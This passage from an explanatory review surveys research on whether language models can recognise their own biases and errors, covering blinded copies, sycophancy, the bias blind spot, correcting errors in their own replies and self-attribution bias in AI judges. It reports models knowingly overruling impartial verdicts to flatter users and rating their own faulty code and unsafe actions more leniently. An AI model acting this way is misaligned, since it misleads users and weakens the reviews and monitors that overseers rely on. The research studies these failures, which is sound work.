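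To test how much a properly blinded copy could help, the researchers removed the information themselves and gave both models the copy's answer. The models nearly always followed it. Their responses were closer to the blinded ones than when they had no instruction, and neither model significantly favoured any group.

This is good evidence for a way to remove a bias, but much weaker evidence that a model can notice one. The models only had to repeat an answer that the copy produced without the information. They did not have to compare that answer with a biased decision of their own, or identify how race had affected their decision. The procedure also requires someone to know which fact to hide, and hiding it helps only when it should be irrelevant. Christian and Mazor acknowledge that a fair decision sometimes requires knowing the fact.

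### When a model overrules its blinded copy

The same researchers studied sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. They wrote 60 disputes, such as one between flatmates about when to wash up, with an account from each side. Every prompt included both accounts, and only their order and labels changed, so each account was sometimes "my side" and sometimes "their side". An impartial model would support the same account under either label.

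Labelling an account as the user's raised Qwen's support for it by an average of 16.10 logits and GPT-4.1's by 9.34. Qwen favoured the user in all 60 disputes, while GPT-4.1 favoured the other side in a minority of them. Qwen's gap stayed above 11 logits whichever instruction it was given. Most instructions reduced GPT-4.1's gap to between 2.5 and 6.6 logits, but telling it not to be sycophantic produced a bias of 5.94 logits against the user.

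For the blinded copy, the researchers replaced "my side" and "their side" with random letters. Both models usually accepted the copy's verdict, but more often when it favoured the user. Qwen followed 94% of the verdicts for the user and 89% of those against the user, while GPT-4.1 followed 83% and 76%. The difference was not significant under every instruction, but some sycophancy remained under all of them.

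Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, because they saw an impartial verdict and overruled it. The result rules out a simple lack of information, but "knowingly" also implies that the model recognised its answer as biased, which the experiment did not test. The "my side" label was still in the conversation and may have kept biasing the answer towards the user, as it did before the copy gave its verdict.

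### Do models think they are less biased than others?

The experiments so far concern particular decisions. The human blind spot is an error in how people compare their own bias with other people's, and researchers lack good direct tests of whether models make the same error.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, came closest to testing this. They gave models a large set of psychological questionnaires, including Scopelliti and colleagues' 14-item blind-spot scale. GPT-4o and DeepSeek did poorly on the blind-spot scale, although both beat people on most other reasoning tests. Bard, an early Google chatbot, did better than people on the blind-spot scale. On a separate questionnaire about how they make decisions, all the models rated themselves more rational than people rate themselves.

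These scores are hard to interpret. The researchers asked each model to answer as a survey participant, so a model may have written what a typical human participant would. They also warn that the models may have been trained on such questionnaires. A model could then give a modest answer because it has learned that modest answers are correct.

A language model that sincerely rates itself as less biased might be correct. A large average gap between how people rate themselves and how they rate others reveals an error only when they compare themselves with a group like their own, and this scale compares a language model with the average American. The model may be less prone to some biases, such as those that protect a person's self-esteem, and more prone to others. Its score can show a blind spot only if someone also measures how biased it is.

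For a better test, researchers could give several models the same bias tasks, then ask each to predict its own results and the others'. They could compare the predictions with the actual results, and repeat the questions with the models' names swapped. If models consistently underestimated their own bias but judged other models accurately, they would show something close to the human blind spot.

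Bentley, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *What social stratifications in bias blind spot can tell us*, use the blind spot to study social bias in models and people. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found that models can pass tests that ask openly about social bias and still show stereotyped associations on indirect tests. This is a good reason not to take a model's general statements about its fairness at face value. They compare such models to people who sincerely endorse equality but have subtle biases.

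### Metacognitive myopia

*Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* (Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter, 2024) offers a theory of why models would miss their own biases. Metacognition means thinking about one's own thinking. The psychologist Klaus Fiedler used "metacognitive myopia" to describe how people are often good at using the information in front of them but bad at asking where it came from and whether it is valid. For example, someone may average ten restaurant reviews quite accurately without considering that the owner wrote six of them.

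The theory divides metacognition into monitoring, which checks whether information and reasoning are sound, and control, which corrects the answer if they are not. Scholten and colleagues argue that language models learn the patterns in their data very well but lack both processes. A biased answer may therefore come from accurate learning, because a model that faithfully follows lopsided text in its training data or prompt will give a lopsided answer.

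They predict five kinds of error:

- **Invalid information:** a false or discredited statement keeps influencing the answer.
- **Repetition:** ten copies of one news report count as more evidence than a single copy.
- **Base rates:** a model neglects how common something is in general. For example, it might treat a positive test for a very rare disease as near-certain proof of illness.
- **Frequency:** whatever appears most often wins, even if it appears often only because of how someone collected the data.
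- **Nested data:** a model draws conclusions about individuals or subgroups from overall totals.

Hospital statistics illustrate the last of these. Suppose hospital A cures 95 of 100 mild cases and 630 of 900 severe ones, while hospital B cures 810 of 900 mild cases and 60 of 100 severe ones. Hospital A has the higher cure rate for both mild cases (95% against 90%) and severe ones (70% against 60%). But B's overall rate is higher, 87% against 72.5%, because A treats far more severe cases. A model that relied on the overall rates would wrongly recommend B for every patient.

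The researchers consider the first three errors well documented and present the last two as predictions that still need testing. As a remedy, they suggest having a model use hidden, parallel lines of reasoning to check for such errors before it answers.

The theory fits the self-blinding results, where race and gender kept influencing decisions after an instruction to disregard them. Its claim that models lack monitoring and control altogether is too strong, because chat models reject many false statements in a user's message and reasoning models correct some of their own steps. Its distinction between monitoring and control is more useful. When Claude rejected a loan application without mentioning religion, nothing in its reasoning suggested that it had monitored religion's influence. When a reasoning model writes that a hint came from an unauthorised source and then follows it anyway, the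 failure looks more like one of control. A reminder to watch for bias might help with monitoring but would do little for control.

The theory also describes something different from the human blind spot. It concerns how a model treats information, regardless of whose answer it is, so it gives no obvious reason to expect a model to notice the same bias more easily in someone else's work than in its own.

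### What can self-reports establish?

If a model's response mentions, unprompted, that a hint or a name influenced the answer, the reader can test this by running the case again without that hint or name. A response that mentions no influence is much less informative, because in Young's experiment nearly a third of the answers that switched to the hinted option came with reasoning that did not acknowledge the hint.

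High disclosure rates would not show that a model can tell when a hint has influenced it either, because these experiments count only the cases where the hint changed the answer. A model that ended every reply with "the hint may have influenced me" would score 100% without being able to tell those cases from the rest. As with detecting mistakes, a fair test must also measure the rate of false alarms, which here are claims of influence when the answer would have been the same without the hint.

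A self-report is easier to check if it is a prediction. A tester can verify "I would have given this application a 6 if the name had been Daniel" in seconds, whereas "I try to be fair" predicts nothing that a tester could check. Both models did badly when the self-blinding experiments tested them on something similar.

Training may improve this ability. Christian and Mazor cite work by Binder and colleagues, who trained models to predict their own behaviour and found that the models could then estimate how they would answer hypothetical questions. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to have arbitrary preferences, and the models could report those preferences accurately. In both cases the researchers knew the right self-description. Neither result shows that a model would recognise a bias that nobody had planted or thought to ask about.

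## Do models correct more errors when the errors are presented as someone else's?

Chat models correct far more planted errors when they are in a user's message than when the same words are in the model's own reply. The benefit is much smaller for mistakes the models made themselves. Three small models corrected only 4% to 11% of these mistakes when they were presented as a user's. In other experiments, repeating a false claim under a new label made models much more likely to flag it as wrong, but hardly changed their final answers.

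### The same error in two places

The "1 + 1 = 3" example comes from the easiest of the three collections that Tsui used. It has 286 questions that need almost no reasoning, such as which letter comes after A, each with a wrong answer attached. The second collection has 1,313 school maths problems from GSM8K. GPT-4.1 rewrote each solution to include one mistake, such as a misread question or an arithmetic slip, and a second model checked that the mistake led to a wrong answer.

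The third collection has 448 harder problems with solutions in which a language model made a genuine mistake. One problem asks how many ways five Democrats, five Republicans and one independent can sit around a circular table if each party sits together. The three groups can sit in two orders, and the five members of each large party can sit in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, so the answer is 2 × 120 × 120 = 28,800. The flawed solution uses 60 instead of 120 and arrives at 7,200.

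Tsui tested each error in two positions. In one, the wrong answer or solution was in the model's own reply, which the model could continue. In the other, it was in the user's message, straight after the question, and the model wrote a new reply. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged whether the model had reached the right final answer. Gemini and two other models all gave the same verdict on 95% of a sample of 238 responses.

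The main experiment used 14 openly available models, because most closed ones don't let a developer write part of the model's reply. Half belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, and the rest come from Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Mistral. None wrote a long chain of thought before answering, because Tsui turned this feature off in the Qwen models that have it.

To compare models that differ in ability, Tsui calculates what proportion of its corrections a model loses when the error is in its own reply:

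**blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)**

Suppose a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is in the user's message, but only 28% of the time when the error is in its own reply. Dividing 0.28 by 0.80 gives 0.35, and subtracting that from 1 gives a blind spot of 0.65, or 65%. A score of zero means the model does equally well in both cases, and a negative score means it does better with errors in its own reply.

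### How large is the gap?

The average blind spot across the 14 models was 64.5%. Tsui also tested two closed Anthropic models that allowed the same procedure, and found blind spots of 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Each pair of figures in the table shows accuracy with the error in the user's message, then accuracy with the error in the model's reply.

| Collection | Average of 14 open models | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude Sonnet 4 |
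|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy questions | 91.0% / 49.9% | 82.2% / 69.2% | 99.7% / 42.7% |
| School maths | 88.1% / 18.3% | 88.4% / 32.8% | 97.4% / 65.5% |
| Harder maths | 62.0% / 20.0% | 38.2% / 8.0% | 87.7% / 57.6% |

The gap also appears on easy problems. Claude Sonnet 4 corrected almost every very easy error in the user's message, but fewer than half of those in its own reply. The gap extends beyond maths too. Tsui found that four open models had an average blind spot of 62.8% on logic and object-tracking puzzles from Tyen and colleagues' collection.

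Individual models differ greatly, however. On the very easy questions, Meta's Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own reply, while Qwen3-14B corrected 0.4%. The average of 64.5% is therefore a poor predictor of how any particular model will behave. Reasoning models had small or even negative blind spots in the same tests.

The blind spot percentage can also be higher when the gap in accuracy is smaller. Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy fell by about 30 points on the harder maths and about 56 points on the school maths. But its blind spot was larger on the harder maths (79% against 63%) because it corrected fewer of those errors even when they were presented as someone else's. Readers need both accuracy figures as well as the percentage to know how many errors a model misses.

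### What the comparison changes

These results rule out ignorance as the main explanation for the gap, but the two versions differ in more than whose error it seems to be.

A user's wrong answer invites a reply in a way that the model's own answer does not. The scoring adds to this difference because a model can get the right answer in the user version by solving the problem from scratch, without finding the user's mistake. Tsui did find that models used words such as "but" and "however" more often when the error was the user's, so at least some of them were probably objecting to it, but the accuracy figures don't measure how often models detected the error.

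When an error's label changes, its position changes too, so an effect of position can look like an effect of ownership. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), AI agents from several companies passed material along a chain and had to work out where a fault had entered it. When the agents came from three companies, GPT agents were right 13.4% of the time if the fault came from their own company and 44.3% if it came from another. This difference disappeared when the researchers compared agents at matching positions in the chain, which suggests that it came from position rather than reluctance to blame their own company. Even when all the agents came from a single company, accuracy one step from the fault ranged from 5.4% to 97.7%, depending only on where in the chain the fault entered.

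When an experimenter inserts an error into a model's reply, the error carries the "assistant" label, but the model didn't write it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured how certain Llama-3.1-70B was about the next token as it processed its own answers and those of four other models. It was more certain with its own text, and the "assistant" label separately increased its certainty. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models whether text in their own turns came from elsewhere, and some could tell. A model might therefore treat its own errors differently from inserted ones.

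Tsui's main experiment varies only where the error appears. A better design would vary the apparent author and the actual author separately, as *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) does for models that rate a piece of work.

### Errors the models really made

Tsui also tested three small models on their own mistakes, taken from existing collections of model answers. Each model had already left these errors uncorrected in its own reply, so the experiment measured only how many it corrected when they appeared in a user's message.

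| Model | Source of the errors | Number of errors | Corrected in a user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | Maths | 198 | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths | 172 | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths | 274 | 9.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths, second collection | 138 | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Factual questions | 76 | 5.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual questions | 130 | 10.8% |

The models corrected about 74 of their 988 errors, or 7.5%. Qwen2.5-7B corrected 89.5% of the injected school maths errors when they were in the user's message, but only 6.4% of its own maths errors. The two tests used different problems, and some of those in the test of its own errors were much harder. Excluding two sets of competition problems raised the rate for its own errors to 12.5%, still far below 89.5%.

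Tsui treats 4.3–10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors that a model has the knowledge to correct, because it may also have had the knowledge to correct some that it missed.

This result is a lower bound on what the models know, but not on how much the new label helps. Tsui chose answers that the models had got wrong, and a model that tries the same problem again will sometimes get it right by chance, so some of the 74 corrections may have had nothing to do with the label. To isolate the label's effect, a researcher would have to ask the model to recheck the same answer while it was still in the model's own reply.

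The result also supports Tsui's warning that the 64.5% average does not estimate how often models fail in everyday use. The models could correct most of the injected errors, whereas many of their own mistakes probably come from not knowing enough.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and leaves 100 errors uncorrected. At the rates in the table, presenting its answers as a user's would lead it to correct 4 to 11 of those errors. If this also led the model to change 11 of its 900 correct answers (just over 1%) to wrong ones, even the larger gain would disappear. Tsui's benchmark can't measure how often this would happen because every item in it contains an error.

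Injected errors are also a poor substitute for real ones in training. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained models to recognise and correct artificial mistakes in chains of reasoning. This did not significantly improve the models' performance, even on simple tasks. When a model did detect its own error, it often repeated the mistake in its correction. The researchers attribute much of the failure to differences between artificial errors and the ones models make. The experiment tested training rather than labels, but it is another reason not to assume that results with injected errors apply to real ones.

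### Repeating a claim under a new label

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) left the error in the model's reasoning and added a second copy elsewhere in the conversation. They tested agents, here meaning models that work through a task over several turns and write their intermediate reasoning in marked "thought" blocks. They added a thought block containing a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, let the agent continue for two turns, and kept only the tasks in which it failed to correct the claim.

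They then asked the agent to audit its reasoning, explicitly identify any intermediate result that looked wrong, and correct it before giving a final answer. In the baseline condition, the agent received only this instruction. In the other conditions, a byte-identical copy of the false claim appeared before the instruction as a user message, a calculator's output or an entry in a "memory" block in a system message. Qwen2.5-72B judged whether the agent had explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

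The researchers tested nine models on arithmetic, puzzles about the order of five items, and a multiple-choice version of such puzzles. They used 12 combinations of model and task type, with 30 tasks in each. The table covers seven of these combinations and shows how many times out of 30 the agent identified the false claim.

| Model and task | No second copy | User message | Tool result | Memory entry |
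|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0 | 18 | 1 | 26 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, ordering puzzles | 0 | 28 | 8 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 5 | 13 | 13 | 21 |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 12 | 27 | 26 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 16 | 28 | 27 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, arithmetic | 20 | 22 | 20 | 27 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, arithmetic | 23 | 28 | 24 | 28 |

At least one new label produced a statistically significant gain in 10 of the 12 combinations. The largest gain in each of these 10 ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points, and nine of them still had a significant gain after correction for multiple comparisons. In the two combinations without a significant gain, the agents already identified at least two-thirds of the false claims in the baseline condition, so they had less room to improve. In a smaller test, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 identified the false claim in all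 57 trials, with or without a new label.

The exact sizes of these gains are uncertain. When the researchers reran Qwen2.5-72B on the same arithmetic tasks, the baseline rose from 5 to 9 out of 30 and the result for memory entries rose from 21 to 24, though the gain barely changed. The sample includes only tasks in which the agent had already missed the error, so the results don't show how often agents miss errors in general.

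Not all the labels present the claim as someone else's. A user message does, but a reader could easily assume that an agent wrote the entries in its own memory. The memory label still worked best in seven of the 12 combinations, including most of those with arithmetic, so moving a claim out of the current chain of thought may matter more than attributing it to another author.

### Does the second copy only point to the error?

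In the baseline condition, the agent has to find the false claim among all its other steps. In the other conditions, the agent also sees the claim displayed separately, and this second copy might help by showing where the error is. This alternative explanation is plausible because Tyen and colleagues found that models corrected more wrong answers when they were given the location of the first mistake.

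Chen and colleagues explain their results by what they call addressability, an agent's ability to treat a claim as a separate object that it can name and reject. In their view, the agents can check their earlier steps but haven't learned to contradict a specific thought of their own. Training gives models much more practice at responding to messages from others. When the claim appears in such a message, the agent can write that "the memory" contains a mistake and explain why.

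To separate the two explanations, the researchers varied how the second copy appeared in Qwen2.5-72B's arithmetic tasks.

| Form of the second copy | False claims identified, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| Another thought block | 7 |
| System message with a nonsense tag | 9 |
| Square brackets, no role label | 10 |
| After the word "NOTE", no role label | 11 |
| XML-style tags, no role label | 12 |
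| User message | 13 |
| System message tagged "note" | 15 |
| System message tagged "memory" | 21 |

Repeating the claim in another thought block had little effect. The copy came just before the audit instruction, as the memory entry did, so neither repetition nor recency explains the memory entry's larger gain. However, the copy may have been a poor way to point out the error, since an agent could take a repeated thought as confirmation of the first one rather than as a sign that something was wrong.

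Setting the claim apart without a role label raised the number to between 10 and 12. That increase is roughly a third to two-fifths of the full gain, and it probably comes from making the claim stand out. A user message did about as well, at 13, so for this model and task there is little evidence that attributing the claim to a user helped more than drawing attention to it. The researchers didn't repeat the full series of comparisons with Llama, which gained much more from a user message.

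The remaining gain from the memory entry seems to come mainly from the word "memory", since a nonsense tag in the same kind of system message did no better than brackets. This result also counts somewhat against addressability, because a claim inside a nonsense tag is just as separate as one inside a memory tag. The agent may have learned that a memory is a record it should check, or may find it easier to write a sentence about a memory than about an unfamiliar string of letters. In either case, the label's meaning would matter more than its role in the conversation.

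The researchers also tried making the agent more suspicious of its own work without adding a second copy. When they replaced the audit instruction with a warning that earlier thoughts might contain errors, Qwen identified only 1 of the 30 false claims. After a warning that the arithmetic might be wrong, it identified none. When they told it to restate its intermediate results and then verify them, it identified 7. According to Chen and colleagues, the agents usually recalculated the answer correctly but didn't mention the false claim.

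This shows that general self-distrust is a poor substitute for the new label, but the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the audit instruction explicitly asked the agent to identify any wrong result and the prompts that replaced it may have emphasized this less. The exact wording did matter. When the researchers asked the agent to point out any wrong intermediate value "by name", it identified 10 of the 30 claims without a second copy and 12 with the memory entry, so the gain was no longer significant. Across four other wordings, the gain ranged from 27 to 53 percentage points and was largest with the instruction used in the main experiment.

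The evidence therefore rules out repetition alone as the explanation, but not a combination of pointing to the claim and making it easier to discuss. A stronger test would specify which of the agent's thoughts to check without changing the thought's label. For example, one instruction to check a step could call it "your earlier step, 5 × 16 = 96", and another could attribute the same step to a user. If the agent corrected the error equally often in both cases, the apparent author would not matter. The researchers suggest a similar experiment, in which the audit instruction refers to a tagged part of the agent's own reasoning.

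Pointing to the claim also makes their comparison with existing methods hard to interpret. Qwen identified 2 of the 30 claims with Madaan and colleagues' feedback-and-rewrite method, compared with 24 when the claim appeared as a memory entry. But the memory entry contained the claim that Qwen was supposed to find. In practice, something else would have to locate a suspicious step before it could be relabeled, and would sometimes choose a correct step.

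Every relabelled claim in the experiments was false, so the results don't show how agents would respond to a correct claim under a new label. An agent that objected to anything displayed separately would have scored perfectly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but think agents are unlikely to object to correct claims, because the agents seldom accepted false claims from outside their own reasoning. This is weak evidence, because an agent that rejects false claims may also reject true ones.

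### Naming an error without changing the answer

The agents' final answers barely improved, even when the agents identified many more errors. Llama-3.3-70B identified none of the 30 false arithmetic claims in the baseline condition but reached the right final answer in 21 tasks. It had often recalculated the value without mentioning that its earlier claim was wrong. With the memory entry, it identified 26 of the claims but gave only 17 right answers. With the tool result, it identified one claim and gave 26 right answers.

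The researchers checked final accuracy only for Llama and Qwen, and none of the changes was statistically significant. With only 30 tasks, they could easily have missed a moderate improvement or decline, but the results don't support the idea that a new label greatly improves accuracy. Explicitly identifying the error may still be useful if another program or person will rely on the intermediate result, because a correct final answer wouldn't reveal that the earlier number was wrong.

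Where a false claim first appears can affect the answer much more. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues added a false claim to arithmetic tasks that Qwen had solved correctly. Qwen adopted the claim as its final answer in 25 of 30 tasks when it appeared in Qwen's own thoughts. When the claim appeared only in a user message, tool result or memory entry, Qwen adopted it at most once. But when the prompt told Qwen to treat the memory as true and not verify it, Qwen adopted the claim in 21 tasks.

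In Tsui's benchmark, accuracy rose sharply when the error moved to the user's message. This seems to conflict with the finding that relabelling barely changed final answers, probably because the two baselines differ. In Tsui's baseline, nothing prompts the model to recheck an error in its own reply, and Llama-3.3-70B reached the right answer for only 27.5% of the school maths problems. In their baseline, Chen and colleagues instructed the same model to audit its reasoning, and it reached the right answer in 70% of the arithmetic tasks without any change of label.

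The tasks and errors differed, so the gap between 27.5% and 70% doesn't measure the effect of the instruction. But it does suggest that much of the blind spot Tsui measured comes from models carrying on, or stopping, when they aren't prompted to check. This fits Tsui's finding that adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the blind spot, even though the error stayed in the model's own reply.

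## Do models rate their own work too kindly, and does it help to name another author?

Language models often rate the same work more favourably when it appears in their own part of a conversation than when a user presents it in a new conversation. Telling a model who wrote the work usually has a much smaller effect. It is less clear whether models prefer their own work to other models' work, because much of the apparent favouritism disappears when researchers account for the quality of the work and the difficulty of judging it.

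### Self-attribution bias and self-preference

Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate work more favourably when the conversation implies that the model produced it. Researchers measure it by keeping the work the same and changing only how the conversation presents it. If a model gives the same program 8 out of 10 in one conversation and 5 in another, at least one rating must be wrong.

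Self-preference is a model's tendency to choose its own outputs over those of others, or to score them higher. This may be justified, because the model's outputs may actually be better. Suppose one model gets 90% of a set of maths problems right, a weaker one gets 60%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 100 problems, only the stronger model will be right on about 36, and only the weaker one on about 6. A perfect judge would choose the stronger model's answer in 36 of those 42 cases, or 86%. If the stronger model were the judge, it would seem to favour itself heavily even though every choice was correct.

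Developers use models to compare other models, supply rewards during training, and check an agent's work before it takes effect. Either bias could distort these judgments.

### The same code in three places

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues studied ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Their clearest test used SWE-bench, a collection of real problems that programmers had reported on the code-sharing site GitHub. They picked problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that many solutions would be faulty. Each model wrote a patch (a change to the code) and rated its correctness out of ten. Software tests then showed whether the patch worked.

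In one condition, the model wrote the patch and rated it in the same reply. In another, the patch was in the model's previous message, and the user asked for a rating of "the above patch". For the baseline, the researchers put the patch in a user message in a new conversation. The marking scheme was the same each time.

The researchers used a statistic called AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge would score 1.

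When GPT-5 rated its own patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in a later turn and 0.89 in the same reply. In 100 pairs of one faulty and one working patch, GPT-5 would therefore rate the faulty patch higher about once in a fresh context and about 11 times in the same reply. One passage in the paper seems to attribute the lower figures to Claude Sonnet 4, but according to the caption of the chart that shows them, GPT-5 both wrote and rated the patches.

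GPT-5 raised its ratings of faulty patches more than those of working ones when the patches were in its own replies, which narrowed the gap between them. If it had added one point to every patch, the AUROC would have stayed the same, because it depends only on the order of the ratings, and a developer could have corrected for the increase by raising the pass mark. But if a working patch goes from 8 to 8.5 and a faulty one from 4 to 7, a developer who accepts anything rated 7 or above will now approve both.

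GPT-5's score in a fresh context also shows that it could recognise nearly all of its faulty patches. By contrast, the small models in Tsui's tests corrected few of their own mistakes, even when those mistakes appeared in a user's message. But GPT-5 is far more capable than those models, and rating a patch is easier than repairing one.

The bias was strongest when models rated their own work. It was much weaker, and often absent, when the researchers inserted another model's patch into the rater's side of the conversation. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches this way, the AUROC stayed at 0.99, so the wording of the request alone can't explain GPT-5's lower scores. A developer who tests a reviewer on a stock set of faulty programs could therefore easily miss the problem, because the reviewer wrote none of them.

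Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more tokens for reasoning before it rated the security risk of code did not consistently change its bias. Longer reasoning weakened the bias in some cases, perhaps because the added text made the conversation less like the one in which the model had written the code.

Models also tended to rate unsafe actions as less risky when the conversation showed the model itself taking them. Most of these other tests had no independent verdict to compare the ratings with, so they show that the ratings shifted but not how much accuracy the models lost.

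In a simpler test, models rated every option in multiple-choice questions, chose one and then rated them all again. They tended to raise their rating of the option they had chosen, although the effect was generally weaker and less consistent in question-answering tasks than with code.

### Stated and implied authorship

The request for a rating came in a later turn and did not say who had written the patch, but the patch was in the model's own message, which implied that the model had written it. To test whether stating this directly would have the same effect, the researchers showed models code with security flaws in a fresh context. They told the model that it had written the code, told it that another model had, or said nothing about the author.

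These statements barely changed the ratings, and each model's averages were typically within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. The risk ratings fell much further when the code instead appeared in the conversation where the model had written it.

Where the work appears in the conversation therefore matters much more than a sentence about who wrote it. Telling the model to "treat this as another agent's answer" is a weaker remedy than moving the work into a new conversation, because the instruction leaves the work where it is.

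However, the experiment tested the reverse of this instruction. It told the model that code in a user's message was the model's own, whereas the instruction tells the model that work in its own message is someone else's. A statement about authorship could have more effect in the second case. The averages could also hide larger shifts in individual ratings that cancel out. Even so, nothing in the results suggests that a sentence about authorship could undo most of the effect of position.

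### How much can a label change a rating?

Newer models also respond to stated authorship, by a similar amount. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, asked ten models to choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, each describing an event, character, setting or style. The models then rated one another's selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence. The models didn't write stories, so the judges couldn't be responding to a familiar prose style.

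For each judge, the researchers matched 40 of its own selections with 40 from other models that it had rated about equally without labels. They then asked the judge to rate each selection again, this time labeled as either "your own selection" or "another language model". The labels were correct half the time. Selections labeled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher on average than those labeled as another model's, regardless of which model had actually chosen them.

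A shift of 0.43 on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 7% of the range. The half-point limit in *Self-Attribution Bias* is about 5% of a ten-point range, so the two studies' figures are fairly close. Chae's team then repeated the experiment with research proposals, which are closer to the work people ask models to review. The "own" label raised overall scores by only about 0.2 on a scale from 1 to 10 and slightly lowered scores for feasibility.

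All ten judges gave higher ratings under the "own" label than under the other label, but for different reasons. The table compares some of their ratings with the same judges' ratings without a label.

| Judge | Change with "your own selection" | Change with "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
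| Qwen3.6-35B | +0.13 | −0.52 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |

GPT-5.5 rated work about a third of a point more harshly when it was labeled as another author's than when it had no label. Claude Opus 4.7 rated the work almost the same in both cases, so removing the "own" label would change its ratings as much as replacing it with another author's.

This experiment can't show whether the label makes a judge more accurate as well as harsher, because a set of story ingredients has no right answer. The AUROC results for GPT-5's patches do show better discrimination, but the researchers achieved it by moving the work to a fresh context.

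Naming a particular model can introduce another bias. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judge blog posts they had written. Gemini preferred its own posts 45.3% of the time without labels, but only 11.3% of the time with accurate labels. Support for Claude's posts fell from 60% under their true label to 18.5% when the researchers labelled them as Gemini's. The judges, including Gemini itself, seem to have marked posts down because of Gemini's reputation. These shifts look much larger than those in Chae's ratings, but they measure choices between posts, and a slight bias can decide a close choice.

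### Recognition or familiarity?

Early research on self-preference tested whether models prefer their own work. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles from two collections. They showed each model one of its own summaries beside one by a person or another model, without saying who had written either. They asked the model which was better and, separately, which it had written.

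The models tended to prefer their own summaries, and GPT-4 identified its own 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries, GPT-4 reversed its preference in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%. The researchers averaged the models' confidence over both orders to correct for this.

To test whether recognition leads to preference, Panickssery's team trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries, using 500 articles. Both models became more than 90% accurate, and the better a model was at recognising its summaries, the more it preferred them. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the lengths of summaries, showed the same relationship. This suggests that recognition leads to preference, but the team acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove it. The training may also have taught the models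 to pick their own text whenever they compared two summaries, whatever the question.

The same team also labeled each summary with its source. When they swapped the labels on one collection, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary labeled with their own name. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on the other collection, or for Llama 2 on either one. Naming an author can therefore change which summary a model prefers, but not reliably.

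Wataoka and Takahashi (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that models prefer text that is familiar to them. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict each next word of a text. Compared with human raters, models gave higher scores to low-perplexity text whether or not they had written it. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, so a preference for familiar text would look like favouritism towards its own work.

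The familiarity explanation also fits evidence that the bias extends beyond a model's own work. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges favoured models from the same family or models that behaved like them. These judges hadn't written the text they favoured, though they might have mistaken it for their own. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that a judge's self-preference also depends on the style of the responses and on the data used late in the judge's training.

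A convincing label naming another author might change a model's judgement if the model favours text it recognises as its own. The label is less likely to help if the model favours text that is easy to predict, because the words are just as predictable under another name. Familiarity alone can't explain self-attribution bias, because GPT-5 rated the same patches differently when only the conversation around them had changed.

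### When a model is right to prefer its own answer

The early experiments used summaries and conversations, where quality is partly a matter of taste. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used maths, factual questions and programming tasks, where answers can be checked for correctness. Eleven judge models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each compared their own answers with those of seven other models.

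Models that solved more problems were also better judges and preferred their own answers more often. Most of these preferences were correct. When only one of the two maths answers was right and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, its choice was correct 96.6% of the time.

But Qwen still chose its own maths answer 86% of the time when that answer was wrong and the other model's was right. The two figures are compatible because a strong model is seldom wrong when another model is right. For example, suppose that only Qwen is right in 960 of 1,000 comparisons, and only the other model is right in the remaining 40. If Qwen chooses its own answer in all 960 and in 34 of the 40, it misses 85% of its errors, yet its answer is correct in 960 of the 994 cases where it chooses it (96.6%).

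When stronger models got maths and factual questions wrong, they were more likely than weaker models to defend their answers. Writing out their reasoning before giving a verdict reduced this tendency, and it was weakest in reasoning models.

### Would the judge have accepted anyone's wrong answer?

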